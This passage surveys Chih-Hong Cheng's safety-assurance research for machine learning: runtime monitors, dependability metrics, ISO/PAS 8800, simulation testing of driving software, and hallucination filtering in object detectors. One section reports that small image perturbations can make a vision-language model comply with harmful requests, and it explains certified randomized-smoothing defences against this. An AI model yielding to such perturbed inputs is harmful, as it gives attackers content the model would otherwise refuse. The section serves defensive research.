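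False alarms are a more serious problem, and recent work has not solved it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a box monitor on a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The monitor rejected about a fifth of those errors, but it also rejected correct results on 6.6% of all the test images. Adding two monitors, one for flight conditions and one for image properties such as brightness, raised the share of errors rejected to about half, but correct results were then rejected on 31% of all the images. Dario and colleagues concluded that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. They did not test on–off patterns, so the result is weaker evidence against Cheng's version than against the general approach.

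Part of the difficulty is that a monitor of this kind may be meant to detect either errors or out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are unlike the data on which a model was trained. The two differ because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the field had no rigorous method for designing and validating OoD detectors. On–off patterns remain in use, however. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no output of box monitors with a graded score, but for fully connected networks it clusters the training data by the Hamming distance between activation patterns.

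### Metrics for data and networks

A monitor can only react to weaknesses already in the network. To find them earlier, Cheng, Nührenberg, Ruess, Chung-Hao Huang and colleagues proposed eight metrics for robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018).

The scenario coverage metric measures whether a dataset is varied enough. Suppose engineers describe each driving scene by weather (three values), time of day (two), lane (two), curvature (three) and road surface (two). These categories allow 72 combinations, and 40 two-valued categories would allow about a trillion. The metric instead counts pairs of values from different categories, such as "rainy" with "night". The five categories have 57 such pairs, and 40 two-valued categories would have only 3,120, so full coverage is achievable. In one example, six photographs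 of a German motorway covered 32 of the 57 pairs, and a solver proposed a next scene that would add seven more. Even a dataset that covers every pair can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions coincide.

Other metrics examine the trained network. Interpretation precision measures whether a network relies on the right part of an image. The tool covers small areas of the image one at a time and marks those that, when covered, sharply lower the probability of the correct class. If five of nine marked areas lie on the pedestrian, the precision is 5/9, and the network is relying heavily on the background. Another metric measures how far disturbances reduce the network's confidence. In one case, a deliberately misleading change to an image lowered the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69. Cheng and colleagues still had to validate the metrics, and said their ultimate goal was a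 complete and validated set.

### One safety argument

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit that combines the metrics, formal reasoning and monitors. All three authors were at fortiss. They organised the tools with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until each rests on specific evidence. The diagram also shows the assumptions behind the argument.

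The top claim is that the network functions correctly, on the assumption that the hardware and the ordinary software have no faults. The argument then divides this claim by phase of development:

| Phase | Claim | Evidence from the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The data cover the operating scenarios | Scenario coverage, with proposals for missing scenes |
| Training and validation | The network decides correctly and for understandable reasons | Interpretation precision, sensitivity to covered areas |
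| Testing and generalisation | The network tolerates known disturbances and meets its specification | Loss of confidence under disturbance, formal verification |
| Operation | The system warns when training does not support a decision | Activation-pattern monitor |

The formal reasoning applies where engineers can state a property. One example is a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its input is a list with places for ten detected vehicles, and unused places stay empty. If places 9 and 10 are empty, the network must never choose either. The engineer enters this condition and the forbidden output, and the tool checks whether any permitted input produces that output.

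GSN makes gaps in the evidence easier to see, but it cannot show how strong the evidence is. For example, a dataset may cover every pair of conditions while the network still performs badly in some of them. Cheng and colleagues said their diagram might be incomplete and presented it as a basis for extension.

### Use at Audi and in two other applications

Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of the toolkit helped improve Audi's level-3 component for highway driving. At level 3, a car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver must take over on request. The paper gives no measurements from this project, so readers cannot judge how much the toolkit contributed.

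*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two other applications in more detail. Some of its authors worked at fortiss, so this is not an independent evaluation. In the first application, the company Ubotica trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal images. The metrics showed that the network used only some of its neurons, which suggested that it could be smaller. After the developers removed 74% of the network, accuracy stayed at about 77% and prediction took less than half the time.

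The monitor was much less useful. It warned about 27 of 3,483 images and detected 9 of the 784 errors, missing almost 99% of them. The developers found another use for the stored patterns. The application can show a doctor training images with patterns similar to those of the patient's image, to help the doctor check the network's answer.

The second application, by the company ISSD, detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. This is object detection, since the network must also locate each object, although the paper calls both cases image classification. The team left out the monitor because human operators check the alarms. Tests with artificial noise showed an average confidence loss of 95%, and retraining on noisy images reduced this only to between 92% and 94.5%, depending on the type of noise. In a 32-minute test video, the new system found all 97 stationary vehicles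 and all 186 pedestrians, while the old one missed 19 vehicles and 6 pedestrians. The old system used conventional image processing, so most of this gain probably came from the switch to a neural network.

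## Safety arguments, perception and generative AI at Fraunhofer, Chalmers and Oldenburg, 2021 to 2026

The goal diagram in nn-dependability-kit shows which evidence supports which claim, but it cannot prove that the evidence is sufficient. Cheng then worked on this problem at Fraunhofer IKS in Munich, where he headed the research department "Safety Assurance for AI". He also worked on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Automotive IQ's speaker profile lists him as an expert and sub-team lead for it, but does not name the sub-team.

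### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. Manufacturers can use the safety properties it describes to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. The August 2024 draft has chapters on safety requirements, on the choice of AI technologies and development measures, and on data.

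According to ISO, the specification focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer therefore still has to work out which tests and measures make the claim convincing for its own network. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. This one reached ISO's stage 90.92 in February 2026, which means it is due for revision.

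### What a safety argument has to assume

A camera-based object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds. Developers often score a predicted box by Intersection-over-Union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Cheng, Schuster and Burton, at Fraunhofer IKS, pointed out in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) that a prediction with a higher IoU can be more dangerous than one with a lower IoU.

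Cheng and colleagues called a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole label, meaning the box that an annotator drew, because a predicted box can score well and still leave part of a pedestrian uncovered. Suppose a pedestrian fills a label 10 units wide and 20 high. A predicted box of 8 by 20 inside the label scores 0.8 but leaves out a fifth of the area, which the car may treat as free road. A predicted box of 20 by 25 that contains the label scores only 0.4, but a car that never enters a predicted box cannot hit this pedestrian.

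Their safety measure enlarges every box the network predicts. Engineers determine how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to contain its label, then keep the largest width and height factors. In the paper's example, three boxes need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. In operation, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

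The team first argued for the goal G1 from two claims, E1 and E2. They translated all three into logical formulas and tried to derive G1 with PVS, an interactive theorem prover. The derivation worked only after they added E3 and E4.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| E1 | Whatever holds for the network on all training images also holds in operation |
| E2 | On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label |
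| E3 | On every training image, the label covers the actual pedestrian |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C |
| G1 | In operation, the enlarged box covers the actual pedestrian |

E4 is a fact of geometry, but E3 can easily be false. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 units wide, the annotator's label is 8 wide, and the network predicts a box 5 wide. After enlargement the box is 9.5 wide, so it covers the label but not the pedestrian. Testing against the labels can't reveal this error because the labels serve as the ground truth.

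The missing claim also affects attempts to quantify safety. Some engineers assign a confidence to each claim and combine the values with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with uncertain evidence. Full confidence in E1 and E2 might appear to give full confidence in G1, even though G1 does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the combined figure is only an upper bound on confidence in G1.

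Most of the argument depends on E1, which the team called extremely strong. Its formula covers every function of an image, including one that only marks whether the image belongs to the training set. Taken literally, E1 implies that the car will encounter only images from its training data. The team chose this version for simplicity and planned to replace it with measurable evidence. As it stands, the proof shows that the claims fit together but doesn't show that any real detector is safe.

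E2 is also demanding, because it fails if the network misses even one pedestrian in the training data, leaving no box to enlarge. The enlargement also more than doubles the area of every box, so a car might brake for people standing safely beside the road. The paper has no experiment that weighs this drawback against the benefit.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), Burton argued more broadly that engineers need to understand how the causes of a model's weaknesses lead to wrong outputs and then to system failures. He also argued that researchers who propose a safety method should show that it evaluates a specific property of the model and reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. The box-enlarging measure has a clear link to a safety goal, but the 2021 paper does not establish its effect on failure rates. Cheng continued to work on safety-oriented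 scores for detectors, including an "ego-centric" version of IoU in a 2024 paper listed by Chalmers.

### ComOpT: searching for dangerous driving scenarios

ComOpT (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source tool that tests the planning and control software of self-driving cars in simulation. This software can plan a dangerous manoeuvre even if the car detects every pedestrian. According to a footnote in the paper, Cheng worked on the tool as a hobby, not for his employer.

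ComOpT chooses its scenarios by the same pair counting as the 2018 scenario coverage metric, but engineers can also rule out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road. The tool then searches the map for a suitable place and runs the scenario there. For a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, for example, it looks for a junction where the roads meet at angles close to 180, 90 and 90 degrees.

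If nothing goes wrong, ComOpT adds a vehicle where a collision is likely. Suppose the car under test moves into the right-hand lane after *t* seconds. The tool places another vehicle in that lane at speed *v*, about *vt* metres before the point where the car crosses the line. It then adjusts this distance over several runs so that the other vehicle arrives just before the car.

The team used ComOpT to test Apollo 6, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a simulated part of San Francisco. Of the 45 initial scenarios, 5 led to a collision or a near miss, as did 130 of the 273 altered ones. Apollo also failed to make some simple right turns because it had not changed lanes first, and it sometimes ran red lights when it still had room to stop. ComOpT won first place among more than 110 teams in the 2021 IEEE AI Autonomous Vehicle Testing Challenge. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*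 (2022) credits it with finding many Apollo failures.

The tool deliberately searches for collisions, so its collision figures are not accident rates. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable for any driver, and differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's own map caused some of the problems. Pair coverage also gives no estimate of how often the software would fail on the road. Cheng later co-wrote *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which addresses the statistical side of such testing.

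### False detections and a faulty benchmark

At Chalmers and Oldenburg, Cheng returned to out-of-distribution inputs, now for object detectors. A detector trained on road scenes may confidently report a horse as a pedestrian. Cheng and four co-authors call such a false detection a hallucination in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025). A shorter version, limited to the YOLO family of fast detectors, appeared at the robotics conference IROS in 2025, and the extended paper in the journal TPAMI in 2026.

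The usual defence is a filter, a runtime monitor that scores how unfamiliar each detected object is and rejects those that score above a threshold. To compare filters, researchers set each filter's threshold so that it accepts 95% of detections on familiar images, then measure the share of detections on unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts (FPR95). Wu and colleagues found errors in both sets of images.

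About 13% of the objects detected in the supposedly unfamiliar images belonged to classes that the detector had learned, such as cars. When a detector correctly found such a car and the filter correctly accepted it, this still counted as a false detection.

The familiar images, in turn, contained unlabelled camels, penguins and other unfamiliar objects. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects in these images, 30 of which are such animals, and the filter is allowed to reject only 50. If it rightly rejects the 30 animals, it can reject only 20 other objects, so the threshold has to be looser than necessary. If the animals were correctly labelled, all 50 rejections could be familiar objects rejected by mistake, and the threshold could be stricter.

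Correcting the second fault lowered the FPR95 of KNN, one of the best filters, from 70% to 60% in a test with a driving detector. KNN compares each detection with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Another filter barely improved, from 88% to 87%. The benchmark had made some filters look worse than they were, but KNN still accepted six in ten false detections after the correction. The data came from a 2022 paper by another group. Cheng's own team had used them for BAM, a box monitor for object detectors that it published in 2024.

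### Training on lookalikes

Since better filters offered only limited gains, the team changed the detector itself. Detectors learn to separate objects from background, so Wu and colleagues trained an existing detector further to treat lookalikes as background, using about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble the learned classes but do not belong to them. A language model suggested categories of lookalikes, and the researchers checked its suggestions.

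Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here has two parts:

L = L_familiar + λ · L_lookalike

The first part penalises errors on the original training images, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises detections on the lookalikes. Without the first part, a detector could satisfy the second by reporting nothing.

The team tested the method on two new sets of about 1,000 images each, which it had checked for familiar objects. One set contains objects similar to the learned classes, and the other contains less similar objects or only background. None of the test categories appeared among the lookalikes. The table gives the total number of false detections across both sets for detectors trained on BDD-100K, a driving-image dataset. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while RT-DETR uses a transformer.

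| Detector | Original | With KNN filter | After further training | With both | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |

Further training alone removed 84% of YOLO's false detections, compared with 46% for the filter alone. Together, the two measures removed between 72% and 86% of false detections by detectors of everyday objects trained on the PASCAL-VOC dataset.

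The improvement also means losing some real detections. YOLO's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell only from about 0.263 to 0.256, but the filter is designed to reject about 5% of detections on familiar images. Faster R-CNN needed an additional rule that discards a detection when "background" is the most probable class. On the driving data, this rule alone raised the share of correct detections from 61% to 76% but lowered the share of real objects found from 72% to 64%. Some of the lost objects were small or partly hidden. Wu and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, but a missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false one, so tests on a complete driving system would be needed to show whether the car becomes safer.

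The method can also repair a known fault with little data. Training on 100 pictures of horses cut false pedestrian detections on the remaining horse pictures from over 1,000 to about 300. In a separate test, training on 64 pictures removed more than 60% of the false detections and training on 200 removed more than 80%. Adding more pictures beyond that helped little.

Some errors remained after both the training and the filter. YOLO still misclassified a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird and a clothed bear sculpture as a person. Wu and colleagues attribute the monkey error to the green background, which the detector had probably learned to associate with birds. They found that further training shifted the detector's focus from the background towards the object, but evidently not in every case.

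### A certified radius for vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and answers in text. An attacker can alter the image slightly to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. VLMs are far too large for the exact verification of 2017, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses randomized smoothing, which requires no knowledge of a model's inner structure.

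The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote among the model's answers. If the winning answer has probability *p* under this noise, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the vote:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single value may change by up to 0.64, but if every value in a 336 × 336 colour image changes equally, each may change by only about 0.001.

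A VLM can phrase the same answer in many ways, so counting identical texts would be useless. Seferis and colleagues added a second model, the "oracle", which sorts the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. For a robot, the classes can be its possible actions. For general questions, the oracle can group answers with the same meaning.

The oracle sometimes errs. If its error rate is ε and it assigns a share *q* of the answers to the winning class, the true share is:

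p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With *q* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, *p* is about 0.94, so a radius calculated from *q* is smaller than the true one. Seferis and colleagues proved that this holds for any error rate below one half, provided that *q* exceeds one half. Their proof assumes the same error rate in both directions, which a real oracle may not have. If an oracle accepted 40% of harmful answers as harmless but never rejected a harmless one, a true harmless share of 0.5 would appear as 0.7, and the calculated radius would be 0.26 instead of zero.

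The researchers tested the method on the open model LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests from an earlier attack study. Smoothing usually takes tens of thousands of samples per image, but 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. Those 100 samples took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. One of the four requests shown in detail received no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers to it.

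The guarantee is statistical, with 99.9% confidence in these experiments, and it applies to one image and one fixed text at a time. It protects the majority vote, so it does not help a user who receives a single ordinary answer. Attackers can also change the text, which the method does not yet cover.

### Fairness as a deadline

Cheng, his former fortiss co-author Ruess and colleagues applied ideas from linear temporal logic to image generators in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (2024), which appeared at the Runtime Verification conference in 2025. The paper gives Cheng's affiliation as "Chalmers & University of Gothenburg", probably because the two universities run a joint computer science department.

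Fairness here depends on the subject of the image. Cheng and colleagues found, for instance, that images of successful people were varied, but one generator, GLM-4, showed almost only white people when asked for overweight people. Their rule therefore first selects the relevant images, such as those of business leaders. Each group must appear within the first β of these images and again within β images after each appearance.

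A monitor counts the images since each group last appeared. When a deadline approaches, the monitor adds an instruction to the user's prompt so that the generator shows the missing group. If all groups have the same deadline, their long-run shares can differ by at most:

1 − (number of groups) / β

For two groups and β = 5, this bound is 0.6, which allows shares of 80% and 20%. The rule prevents a group from disappearing but does not ensure equal shares, and it works only if the monitor recognises the groups correctly and the generator follows the added instruction. For GLM-4, the enforced series of overweight people was visibly more diverse than the original, but this example shows only that the instruction can work.

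### RobustifAI and the Oldenburg group

The work on vision-language models received money from RobustifAI, an EU project that runs from 2025 to 2028. According to its full title, the project aims to make generative AI more robust through a "human-centric integration of neural and symbolic methods". Cheng takes part at Chalmers with Ilaria Torre and Francisco Gomes. The project also supported a postdoctoral researcher who worked on removing learned information from models and on protecting systems that retrieve documents before they answer.

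In April 2026, the University of Oldenburg's *Team* page listed four doctoral students in Cheng's group, including one shared with Jaguar Land Rover and one with the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A master's student was working with Volvo. After moving to Oldenburg, Cheng could no longer be the main supervisor of group members at Chalmers.

The group now studies the tools engineers use to develop car software as well as the software itself. Cheng co-wrote a 2025 study of code review with language models, and the University of Oldenburg's *Alumni* page for July 2026 lists an internship on trustworthy generative AI for automotive systems engineering. Cheng has also continued to work on monitors. A 2026 paper with Rongjie Yan, a co-author of ComOpT, uses the positions of objects and their changes over time to look for abnormal object detections.
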